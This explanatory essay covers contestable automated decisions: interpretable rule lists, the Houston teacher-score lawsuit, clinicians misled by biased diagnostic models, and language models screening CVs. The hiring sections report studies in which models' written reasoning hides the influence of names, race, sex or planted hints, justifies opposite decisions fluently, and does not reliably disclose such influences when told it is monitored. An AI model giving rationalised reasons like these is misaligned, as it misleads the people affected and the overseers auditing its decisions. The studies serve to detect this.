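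Other comparisons are less one-sided. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network designed to be interpretable. It beat standard interpretable models on nearly all the data sets tested, so those models had missed something in the data. The new network matched XGBoost, a popular program for gradient-boosted trees, on two data sets and fell slightly below it on three. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 data sets. Explainable boosting machines were among the best at predicting quantities, and models designed to be very short took significantly longer to train. An organisation cannot assume that an interpretable model will be as accurate as a black box on its own data, but it can build one and find out, as Rudin's milder proposal would require.

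The most accurate interpretable models may also be hard for the person affected to use. The heart model had 37 inputs, but Rudin estimates that people can hold only about seven things in mind. A lender with such a model could calculate exactly how much each input contributed, but to name four principal reasons it would have to choose what to compare the applicant with, as lenders with points scorecards already do.

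Readable models are harder to build for images and text, because a single pixel or word means little by itself. Rudin describes a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with typical heads and feathers from its training images, and it is about as accurate as the black box it came from. For text, *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* objects that "One cannot replace an LLM [large language model] with a decision tree". It proposes using language models to extract facts from documents and put the result into words, while a readable network of probabilities specified by experts does the reasoning in between. A person could then challenge a particular step. But the paper acknowledges that reliably extracting those facts is an unsolved problem, so the first step might still go wrong for reasons nobody can follow.

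### Equally good models with different reasons

Rudin theorizes that accurate simple models are so common because limited data often allow many different models to perform almost equally well, and a large enough collection of good models probably includes a simple one. The existence of many almost equally good models is called model multiplicity. It also means that several simple models may fit equally well but treat the same person differently.

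In most of the ten rounds on the Florida records, CORELS produced a list of rules that would predict no new charge for a 24-year-old man with two prior offences. In others, the list had an additional rule for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences, and would predict a new charge for him. His prediction would depend on which tenth of the records the researchers had set aside.

Rudin sees this variety as an advantage, because experts can pick the model that makes the most sense to them. The variety also gives the deployer some of the discretion that Bordt and colleagues object to. But with a published rule list, the deployer chooses once, before it knows who will complain, and then has to apply the same rules to everyone. By contrast, a bank that explains a black box could choose a new explanation for every customer.

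### Readable rules can be unjust

The three-rule list predicts a new charge for an 18-year-old man with no criminal record but not for an 18-year-old woman with three prior offences. Anyone who reads the list can see this difference and object to it. The list only reflects a pattern in old records, which does not justify the difference, so a court would still have to decide whether to hold the man's age and sex against him.

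Other problems can't be seen by reading even so short a list, such as a difference in error rates that is found only by counting the errors in each group. CORELS left race out of its rules even when the researchers made it available, yet both its lists and COMPAS wrongly predicted reoffending much more often for Black people than for white people. Angelino and colleagues suggest this may be because the Black people in the data tended to be younger and have longer criminal records, with an average of 4.4 crimes, compared with 2.6 for white people.

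The interpretable heart model had a similar problem. At the cut-off the researchers chose, it detected 89.0 per cent of men's past heart attacks but only 75.4 per cent of women's, and XGBoost had almost the same gap. Bin Tareaf and colleagues reduced the gap to about one percentage point by editing the interpretable model's curves and adjusting its scores for each sex. Separate cut-offs for men and women worked about as well for both models, so reducing the gap did not require a readable model. An interpretable model can also fail in use, as one did in Amsterdam's welfare checks.

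## Language models that give reasons for hiring decisions

A large language model learns from a vast amount of text to continue the text it is given. An employer can have one read a CV, recommend for or against an interview, and write a paragraph of reasons that any candidate could understand. If Article 86 of the AI Act obliges the employer to explain a rejection, sending the candidate that paragraph looks like an easy way to comply.

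A language model's explanation for rejecting a candidate may not be faithful, meaning that the reasons it gives may not have affected the decision. For example, "no experience with cloud software" can be true of a candidate and a sensible reason to prefer someone else, yet have played no part in the rejection. Reading the explanation more carefully will not show whether it did, because the same model can write an equally fluent case for the opposite decision.

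### Names on a CV

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models choose whom to interview from 111 IT workers' CVs. They varied the names and pronouns on each CV to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and left the rest unchanged. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate, using one of four wordings.

Four open models invited Black and white candidates at nearly the same rate when the prompt contained little about the employer. The researchers then added details that a real employer might supply, such as its name, its office locations and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. The racial gap in Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. Across the models and settings, gaps reached 12 points. The gaps always favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, and they persisted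 when the researchers deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's text.

Asking for reasons could change the decisions. When three commercial models used Meta's description and answered only yes or no, they showed a racial gap of 6 to 9 points. The gap disappeared when they had to write brief reasoning first, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates.

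The written reasoning did not reveal the gap. Karvonen and Marks searched it for keywords and had another model, GPT-4o, review it, and neither check found a justification that mentioned race or sex. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained to reason before answering. In one setting, it accepted Black candidates and women at rates 10 to 11 percentage points higher, and for 63 CVs the decision depended on the name. Its reasoning did not acknowledge race or sex in any of those cases.

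### One CV under two names

Researchers test whether stated reasons are faithful by changing one input and seeing whether the decision changes. If it does, they check whether the reasons mention that input.

Karvonen and Marks print one of their pairs in full. The CV describes an IT specialist with about twenty years' experience, mostly in the military, and a degree in electrical engineering. The prompt described a job at Meta with more than 200 applicants and 20 interview places. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted the CV under the name Tamika Williams (she/her) and rejected it under the name Todd Baker (he/him).

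| What the reasoning covered | Tamika Williams, accepted | Todd Baker, rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Military and government work | She may need to adapt, but her skills are transferable | It may not suit a technology company |
| Format of the CV | Could be more polished, but she is worth interviewing anyway | Outdated, and a reason to reject him |
| Modern technology | Her experience may not match Meta's needs perfectly | He lacks experience at modern technology companies |
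| Location | Not raised | Not specified, which could be a problem |

Either column would persuade someone who saw only that one. Baker would conclude that he should tidy up his CV and add newer software, but a CV with the same faults got Williams an interview. The reasons fail the test because the name and pronouns changed the decision, but the reasoning mentions neither race nor sex.

This pair cannot show which of the two mattered, because both changed at once, and it doesn't prove that either did. A language model may answer the same prompt differently on another run, and a particular name might affect the output for reasons unrelated to race or sex. Researchers therefore compare many pairs. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) compared 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in name, using a setting that makes a model's answers repeatable. With GPT-3.5, a model from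 2023, the decision differed in 1,396 pairs. The model favored the candidate with the white-sounding name in 953 of them and the one with the Black-sounding name in 443, a gap of (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. If race had made no difference, the two counts should have been about equal.

Even without such a count, an employer could tell Baker that his CV succeeded under another name. This counterfactual explanation would give him grounds to demand a review.

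### How often the stated reasons leave something out

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) used an early form of this test. The researchers planted misleading cues in prompts, for instance by arranging the worked examples so that the right answer was always "A". Such cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 per cent. Of the 426 explanations they read that supported the wrong answers, only one mentioned the cue.

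In 2025 Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The prompts contained hints, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint influenced the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so length does not show that an explanation is complete. Extra training on difficult mathematics and coding problems raised the rate of disclosure at first, but the rate levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on another.

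Anthropic notes that its questions were too easy to require written reasoning, and that on a harder task a model might be unable to leave out its real reasons. This offers little reassurance in hiring because, as Karvonen and Marks point out, a model can judge a CV without working through it step by step, so its written reasoning can be a rationalisation. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* reports rationalisation even without planted hints, with models sometimes answering yes to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" and giving a plausible argument each time.

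*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Young of twelve open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), whose faithfulness ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, August 2026) reports on fifteen such models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. The researchers gave the models clues to a user's opinions and checked whether their reasoning mentioned tailoring the answer to them. Every model mentioned this less often when it had to infer the opinions from raw material, such as emails, than when the prompt stated them, and less often when the clue came through a software tool than when it came in the user's own message. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably make them mention it more. A recruitment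 system that fetches CVs from a database would combine both conditions, since the CVs arrive through a tool and a name only hints at race.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, turned the test into a search for factors that nobody had thought to check. One language model reads some applications and suggests what might sway a decision. The program then writes two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without it. Let D⁺ be the applications that succeed only with the factor, and D⁻ those that succeed only without it. The program reports a hidden influence if D⁺ and D⁻ differ in size by more than chance would explain, and if

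(number of cases in D⁺ and D⁻ whose reasoning cites the factor) / (|D⁺| + |D⁻|) ≤ 0.3

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, for factors that changed a decision but were cited in the reasoning in at most 30 per cent of those cases. In hiring, five of the seven favoured women without citing sex, and five favoured Black-sounding names without citing race. These effects were about 3 to 5 percentage points. One model favoured Spanish speakers for a software job whose description did not mention languages. The models openly discussed many other factors that influenced them, such as how near a candidate lived.

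In the same study's loan test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often if a sentence in the file linked them to a minority religion. Its reasoning mentioned religion in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair, the reasoning described the same debt-to-income ratio as a serious obstacle in one version and as acceptable in the other. The refused applicant would read that her debts were too high for her income, and an ordinary American refusal notice might give the same reason.

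Grok 4.1 Fast was the most open of the seven models. Its reasoning cited one race-related factor in 67.5 per cent of responses, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4.1. But the test counts a factor as cited even if the reasoning dismisses it as irrelevant, as Grok's reasoning on loans did with demographic details, so citing a factor does not prove that the explanation is honest either.

Newer models may discriminate less. Of the fourteen that Gao and colleagues tested, only GPT-3.5 favoured white candidates. The later ones showed either no clear racial gap or a gap of up to 3 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or sex. The models answered in one word, so they gave no reasons to examine.

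A model that is fair on one task may not be fair on another. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), five mostly older models estimated salaries from 2,484 CVs, each in male and female versions. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 1 to 2.8 per cent. Part of the gap came from adjectives that the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When both versions had the same adjectives, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. The models' written rationales described women as warmer and less forceful, largely because they repeated the added adjectives, so a rationale can pass on a stereotype without mentioning sex.

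### Incomplete or false

Some researchers think these tests are too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model carries out many calculations in parallel, so any account in words must leave most of them out. Reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than false. The paper's 2026 version finds that models mention hints far more often when they have room to write more, up to 90 per cent of the time in some settings. It also finds that a hint can influence the answer through the written reasoning even if the reasoning never mentions the hint.

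Baker's name may have made the reasoning about his CV's format harsher, and that harsher reasoning may then have led to the rejection. If so, the paragraph did help to produce the decision. That matters to researchers studying whether written reasoning affects decisions, but much less to Baker, because the paragraph still leaves out the influence of his name, which he would need to know about to contest the decision.

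*Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* suggests that employers would miss a lot of discrimination if they screened a model's reasoning for prejudiced language. In five models, bias in the written thoughts and bias in the answers were only moderately correlated, at less than 0.6 in most cases.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Interpretability researchers try to find out what a model computes by examining its internal activity instead of its words. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the size of the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, the model described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the model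 had not used it.

As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks compared the average activations for texts about people of different races, and took the difference as a direction u that tracks race. They did the same for sex. They then adjusted each activation v as follows:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far the activation lies along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the averages were 2 and 6, b would be 4, and the adjustment would move every activation to 4 along that direction. The model could then no longer use that direction to distinguish the groups.

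The edit reduced the gaps in interview rates to under 2.5 points, and usually to under 1. It also worked when the CVs carried no names and the only sign of race was a connection to a historically Black or mainly white university. This is good evidence that information about race inside the models influenced their decisions even though their reasoning did not mention it.

An employer could use the same edit to explain a single decision, by running a rejected candidate's CV again with race neutralised and reporting whether the result changed. But in one model the edit also raised the overall acceptance rate from 53.5 to 67.0 per cent, a larger rise than closing gaps of 11 points or less could produce. A candidate's result might therefore change simply because the edited model accepts more candidates of all races.

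Since May 2026 researchers have also been able to turn activations into English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a model together. One copy receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the original activation. The first copy gets a higher reward when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original, so it learns to write descriptions that carry information about the activation.

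A close match does not make everything in the description true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) considers a description of a model as believing it is being tested. That description would pass the same checks if the activation only registered that the prompt looked artificial. Similarly, a description of a job candidate as a Black woman might show that the model had registered her race and sex, but not that either had affected the decision.

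There is also a practical obstacle, because each of these readers is trained for one model, while an auditor will more often meet a customised copy. According to *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), training a new reader for every copy would cost more than the audit. The paper applied an existing reader to three customised models, each of which concealed a different word. The reader produced a different answer for each model from the same text, so it was using information from inside the models and not just guessing from the text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) sets out tests of whether such readers can reveal what a model cannot or will not state, such as the native language of an essay's author. A reader that did this well could help an auditor look for discrimination by national origin.

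None of these methods is ready to support an explanation to a rejected candidate. An employer that rents a commercial model over the internet usually cannot see its activations. A language model also writes the descriptions that the new activation readers produce, so someone would have to check whether they were faithful. Running the CV through the model again under another name is cheaper and easier for the candidate to understand.

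### What people say about their own decisions

People also misreport their reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) compares the failures of models' written reasoning to human bias.

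Human recruiters also discriminate. Keita and colleagues cite a field experiment with more than 83,000 job applications, in which distinctively Black names lowered the rate of contact by 2.1 percentage points. Few of those employers would probably have given race as their reason.

Zerilli and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold machines to a double standard. Like Górski, they observe that people accept a human official's reasons without an account of how her brain works. Those reasons refer to her aims and beliefs, and Zerilli and colleagues think an automated system should have to give reasons of the same kind and no more.

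They are right that a recruiter's account of her own motives deserves no special trust. But Claude's two paragraphs about the IT specialist both give reasons of the kind they describe, and one recommends the interview while the other advises against it, so their standard would accept either. Górski's proposal that language models should draft justifications for decisions has the same problem, because a model that can justify either result does not protect the candidate from an arbitrary choice between them.

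People also have grounds for relying on a human official's reasons that don't depend on how well she knows her own mind. A tribunal can question her, compare her answers with her notes and other decisions, and hold her or her employer responsible. If she rejects Baker because of the format of his CV, she will find it awkward to accept an identical one from Williams the next day. A model that judges each CV in a separate conversation has no earlier decision to be consistent with. It may also work for many employers at once, so a candidate it treats unfairly could be treated the same way wherever he applies.

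On the other hand, a model is much easier to test than a recruiter. A recruiter who saw the same CV under two names would notice, and her second decision would reveal little. An employer can run the same CV through a model a thousand times under different names, and no run affects the next. The employer could do this for every candidate it rejects, but Baker could not do it reliably on his own. He would need the employer's exact prompt, because in Karvonen and Marks's experiments a few paragraphs about the company were enough to make a nearly unbiased model biased.

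## Houston teachers judged by scores they could not check

Public school teachers in Houston, Texas, could not check the scores their employer used against them, because even the employer could not reproduce the scores. A rejected job candidate, by contrast, could test a language model's decision if the employer gave him the prompt and let him run it.

From the 2011–12 school year, the Houston Independent School District rated teachers partly by "value-added" scores, which estimate how much a teacher has improved pupils' results in standardised tests. The system rated Daniel Santos, an award-winning teacher of eleven- and twelve-year-olds, as ineffective, according to the American Federation of Teachers press release *Federal Suit Settlement*. Santos, several colleagues and their local union sued the district in 2014.

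### From test results to dismissal

The software company SAS calculated the scores with a program called EVAAS. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), describes the method in outline. EVAAS compared the average growth in a teacher's pupils' test scores with the statewide average for the same grade or course. The difference was then divided by its standard error, which measures how far the estimate might be off by chance:

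index = (growth of the teacher's pupils − average growth) / standard error

An index between −1 and 1 meant no detectable difference from the average. Teachers who scored from −2 up to −1 were rated "below" average, and those under −2 were rated "well below" it. Two matching bands covered the high scores.

Suppose a teacher's 25 pupils improved by 3 points less than average and the standard error was 1.4. His index would be −3 / 1.4 = −2.14, in the bottom band. If someone had recorded one pupil's result 10 points too low, correcting it would raise the class average by 0.4 points and the index to −2.6 / 1.4 = −1.86, in the next band up. The real calculation had many more steps, but its bands had equally sharp cutoffs. The teachers' expert saw no meaningful difference between −2.01 and −1.99, although they received different ratings.

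Pupils' results made up half of a teacher's overall appraisal until 2014, and 30 per cent in 2014–15. In 2012 the district made low value-added results a reason for not renewing a contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective, and judged principals partly on whether the district met that goal. Between 2011 and 2014 it removed 20 to 25 per cent of these teachers each year. The district said it never dismissed anyone on the score alone, but the judge found evidence that it had.

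### Why nobody in Houston could reproduce a score

SAS treated its code as a trade secret and refused to show it to either the district or the teachers. The district did not check the scores or pay anyone else to do so. It gave teachers a general description of the method, a list of the pupils linked to them, and the share of each pupil's teaching attributed to them. The teachers' expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could, but still failed to reproduce the scores.

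Publishing the formula would not have let teachers check their scores, because each score also depended on other people's data. In a hypothetical district with three teachers whose pupils improve by 4, 6 and 8 points, the average is 6, so the second teacher is average. If the third teacher's figure should have been 11, the correct average is 7, and the second teacher is a point below it even though his own pupils' results are the same. With thousands of teachers, one correction would usually change the other scores very little, but even a small change can put someone in a different band.

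The district told teachers that to recalculate one score, it would have to pay for a new analysis of the entire district, which might change every other teacher's report. The judge called this "house-of-cards fragility" and concluded that no teacher could verify her own score without the data behind every teacher's score. In the Vienna credit case, the court's expert thought CK could check her rating by putting her own data into the formula, but Santos would also have needed the test records of other teachers' pupils, which a school district could not reasonably give to everyone who asked.

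### The ruling and the settlement

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution bars states from taking someone's property without due process of law, and most of the teachers had a property right in their jobs, at least until their contracts ended. Earlier rulings required public employers in Texas to explain a teacher's dismissal in enough detail for the teacher to show any error in the reason given. In May 2017 Judge Stephen Smith ruled that the teachers' due process claim could go to trial, writing that they had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores.

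Smith relied on a 1982 case in which the government had dismissed two air traffic controllers after urine tests showed traces of cocaine. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested. They had received a description of the laboratory's methods and questioned its director, but the appeal court held that they were entitled to test the results for themselves. Smith thought the teachers' argument was stronger in one respect, because drug tests are routine and widely accepted, while experts still disagreed about value-added scores.

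The district argued that the score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider. The Wisconsin court had accepted a similar argument about Loomis's risk score, but Smith found it unbelievable that an officer could freely disregard the number the district used to define ineffective teachers. The European judges later required disclosure to a court in CK's case, but Smith did not order SAS to reveal its secrets, even to a court. He wrote that if secrecy made due process impossible, the proper remedy was to overturn the district's policy and leave the secrets alone.

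The teachers' three other claims failed:

- They argued that the scores had no rational connection with employing effective teachers. Their own expert accepted that the scores were correlated with teachers' effect on test results, and the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools".
- They argued that the system was too vague to show them how to avoid dismissal. Smith replied that they knew a low score could cost them their jobs and had general information about how the system measured them.
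- They argued that the district treated them unequally by making supervisors adjust classroom ratings to match the scores. The district denied doing so, and Smith held that the practice would not violate the right to equal protection anyway.

The right that Smith recognised was therefore narrow. He took an accurate score to mean one that SAS had calculated correctly by its own method from the right data. Santos could use the right to demand a way to find a miscalculation, but not to object that a correctly calculated score was a poor measure of teaching. Loewus (2017), in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*, reports the teachers' claim that the method put teachers of high-achieving pupils or pupils learning English at risk of lower scores. The method could have such a bias even if SAS calculated every score correctly.

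The two sides settled in October 2017, before trial. The district agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss teachers who could not independently test or challenge them. It also agreed to pay $237,000 in legal costs and set up a panel to advise on appraisals. It had ended its contract with SAS in 2016. The settlement did not determine whether Santos's rating had been correct.

### Knowing the reason and showing that it is wrong

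Santos could understand that a low score meant his pupils' results had grown less than expected. If he accepted the score, he could try to get better results from his next class. To contest it, he would have to show that it was wrong about the past year.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* calls the first of these "recourse". Advice on recourse assumes that the decision is sound and that the organisation and the person want the same thing. Someone contesting a decision suspects an error, which the organisation may prefer nobody finds. The useful facts usually differ too. To get a better result next time, a person needs to know what she can change, while evidence of discrimination often concerns things she cannot, such as her race or age.

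*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* defines when a person has grounds to contest. In Santos's case, let y be 1 if he really is ineffective and 0 if he is not. His true data are x, and p(x) is the actual share of teachers with such data who are ineffective. The district chooses a threshold τ for how high this probability must be before it rates someone ineffective. It has only the data on file, x̃, and a model's estimate, p̂. Three decisions may then differ:

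- The decision that fits the facts: d* = y
- The decision that the true data support: d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, otherwise 0
- The decision actually made: d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, otherwise 0

A decision is "normatively contestable" if it differs from the first and "epistemically contestable" if it differs from the second. Suppose the threshold is 0.8. If Santos's correct data give a probability of 0.6, but a wrong list of pupils makes the model estimate 0.9, he can contest the rating on epistemic grounds. If his correct data also give 0.9, the evidence supports the rating, but he can still contest it on normative grounds if he is among the one in ten such teachers who are effective.

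These definitions hold an organisation to its own standards, which is useful in a negotiation. A district that wants to remove only ineffective teachers should care if it has misjudged one. But Houston defined effectiveness by the value-added score, so a correctly calculated low score made a teacher ineffective regardless of any other evidence about his teaching. A bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, but no comparable event would show whether Santos was an effective teacher.

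The paper also proves that common explanation methods, even combined with sound common sense, can only show that a model is wrong somewhere near a person's case. Suppose an explanation that closely fitted the model showed that Santos's rating would have been higher if his pupils had done slightly worse in this year's test. The model would have to be wrong about some similar teachers, but it might still be right about him.

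The paper's three kinds of evidence for overturning a decision would have been hard for him to use. He could not see whether correcting his list of pupils changed his rating, because the district would not rerun the analysis for one teacher. He could not compare his score with those from equally good models unless someone had built them, although the plaintiffs argued that ratings varied greatly with the choice of model. He could offer evidence that EVAAS ignored, such as his teaching awards or a supervisor's observations. But if supervisors had to match their ratings to the scores, as the teachers alleged, those observations were not independent of EVAAS.

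### Rights to evidence

*Beyond Explanation* finds five ways a challenge can fail, and Santos's difficulty is the second. The Houston record is relevant to all five.

| Failure | What the person lacks | The position in Houston |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | A reason | Teachers knew that low pupil growth was the reason |
| Explanation without evidence | A way to check the reason | Teachers had neither the code nor the full test data |
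| Evidence without a forum | Somewhere to present a challenge | Texas law gave them a hearing with witnesses |
| Forum without standards | Clear criteria for winning | Smith doubted that a hearing officer could disregard the score |
| Standards without remedies | A correction after winning | The district would not promptly correct a score it knew was wrong |

The paper proposes giving people rights to verify the data, compare their treatment with that of similar people and test the system. After an unfavourable decision, a person would have 30 days to request access and could then submit up to 50 versions of her file, altered however she chose. The organisation would have to run them on the version of the model used in her case. If a change that should not matter reversed the result, she would have grounds for an appeal and the organisation would have to justify the difference.

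This would suit a model that scores each file separately, as many credit models do. In Houston, each altered version might have required a new analysis of the whole district, at the district's expense. Even then, Santos would learn only how his score depended on his own pupils' data, and an error in another teacher's records could still be affecting it. Checking his score would therefore require an audit by an independent examiner with access to everyone's data.

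*Beyond Explanation* supports its proposal with 168 legal disputes over automated decisions. People with some access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109 resolved cases, compared with 1 of 11 for people without it. Among those with access, the success rate was about 94 per cent whether they had received a detailed explanation or none. Four people had a detailed explanation but no access, and all four lost.

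These figures are weak evidence that access helps people win. Lawyers tend to avoid cases they cannot prove, and strong cases may be more likely to obtain evidence, as the paper acknowledges. One researcher classified all the cases, and the paper's tables give different numbers of cases without access. The researcher also counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, so the measure of access partly reflects how strong their case already was. The Houston lawsuit is not in the sample. The teachers obtained a change of policy by arguing that they could not check their scores, without having to prove any particular score wrong.

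### Errors that a counterfactual can expose

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* sets a lower standard for contesting a decision than *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* does. It asks for information that shows a serious enough possibility of error to justify a review, even if that information would not overturn the decision. An explanation that suggests an error might therefore help Santos get a hearing but not be enough for him to win it.

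The first of the three kinds of error the paper considers is discrimination. Santos would have good grounds for a review if he learned that a different race on his file would have changed his rating, just like the job applicant who would have got an interview if he had been white.

The second is a pattern that holds in general but not for the person concerned. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a model that predicts chronic fatigue in a vegan because vegan diets are often low in iron. The man has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that often causes excess iron, so the usual reasoning does not apply to him. Similarly, Santos might learn that he would have passed if his pupils had started the year with lower marks. If many of them had already been close to full marks, they had little room to improve, and he could argue that low growth did not show poor teaching. The counterfactual would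 help him only because he knew his pupils and understood the limits of the test.

Counterfactuals are much less useful for the third kind, mistakes in data or calculation, because they can be true without revealing the mistake. The paper recommends showing people their records instead, which in his case would include every pupil's results. Those records would not reveal a fault in SAS's software, and a counterfactual calculated with the same software would repeat the fault.

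### Knowing what evidence to ask for

Defenders of explanations reply that rights to evidence are little use to someone who does not know what to look for. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* compares such a person to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows more about his life than his doctor does but may not realise which recent change matters. Someone with 50 chances to test a model could likewise waste them all on the wrong details. The paper therefore suggests providing case workers who know the system and can help people choose their questions, though it accepts that this would be expensive.

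The reply is persuasive, and *Beyond Explanation* largely accepts it by treating a reason as the first stage of a challenge, which the later stages depend on. If the district had told Santos only that he was ineffective, he would not have known whether to ask for test results, notes from classroom visits or complaints from parents. Because he knew the problem was low growth, he could ask for the test results. A more detailed reason would narrow the search further. If it showed that most of the shortfall came from one class, he could start by checking whether that class's list included pupils he had never taught.

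## Doctors shown explanations of a faulty diagnostic model

Santos knew where to look for a mistake because he had been given the reason for his rating. An explanation can also go to a professional who checks a system's output before anyone acts on it, such as a doctor reading a model's diagnosis. A legal right to human review does little good if the reviewer cannot recognise a wrong output. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers of medical AI to make its logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Researchers at the university tested this idea by deliberately making models faulty and giving clinicians explanations of them.

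### An accurate model and a biased one

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published the experiment in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states. They read short cases about patients with acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray. For each patient they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

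The clinicians assessed two cases without AI, to measure their own accuracy. For another six, they saw a model's ratings for the three diseases. The model was reasonably accurate in three of these cases and biased in the other three. One biased model, for example, rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over.

The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to receive a heat map with each rating and 231 to receive the rating alone. A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the model's output. For the age-based model, the map highlighted signs of old age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

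| Share of correct diagnoses | Rating alone | Rating with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Without any model, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. With the biased models, their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points. Adding heat maps raised it by only about 2 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the maps may have helped somewhat, but even the largest gain in that range would not offset the drop.

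In the trial, clinicians who saw biased ratings with heat maps lost 9.1 points, and those who saw the same ratings without heat maps lost more. The explanations failed to protect clinicians, but the trial does not show that they did harm. The position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) nevertheless cites the 9.1-point loss in arguing that explanations can be counterproductive.

Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, that her team had meant the flaws to be obvious and was surprised that clinicians still relied on the biased models. Most of the loss in accuracy came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that patients did not have. The participants were younger than average and answered an online survey, so the result may differ on a ward.

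Heat maps had to counter a strong tendency to accept a machine's advice, which psychologists call automation bias. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions that were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

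### What a heat map leaves out

A heat map shows which area of an image mattered to the model's output, but not which feature in that area mattered. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a highlighted kidney. A doctor recognises the kidney, but cannot tell whether the model responded to its shape or to some irrelevant pattern in the same place.

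A clinician has to interpret an explanation even when it highlights an obviously wrong location. If she sees colour on the patient's bones, she has to work out that the model is responding to age, and then decide how far to discount its rating. She also still has to make the diagnosis, since an 80-year-old may have pneumonia even if the model's rating was based on age.

A heat map that highlights the expected area may make people trust the model more than they should. In 86.7 per cent of evaluations in *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, experts reported more trust after seeing the explanations. The paper cautions that agreement between a heat map and an expert cannot prove that the map reflects how the network decided. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier research found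 many heat-map methods produce pictures that do not depend on the model they are supposed to explain. Misplaced trust in plausible heat maps cannot fully explain Jabbour's result, though, because the heat maps for her biased models were implausible.

### Whether testing should come first

Two years before Jabbour's trial, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021) that doctors should not depend on explanations of single outputs. They thought current methods could help people study a model's general behaviour but were unlikely to make decisions about individual patients safer. A doctor usually has no independent way to check whether the explanation for one patient is right, so she relies on intuition. Ghassemi and colleagues wanted developers to validate models thoroughly instead, on patients from the hospital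 where they developed the model and on patients from elsewhere.

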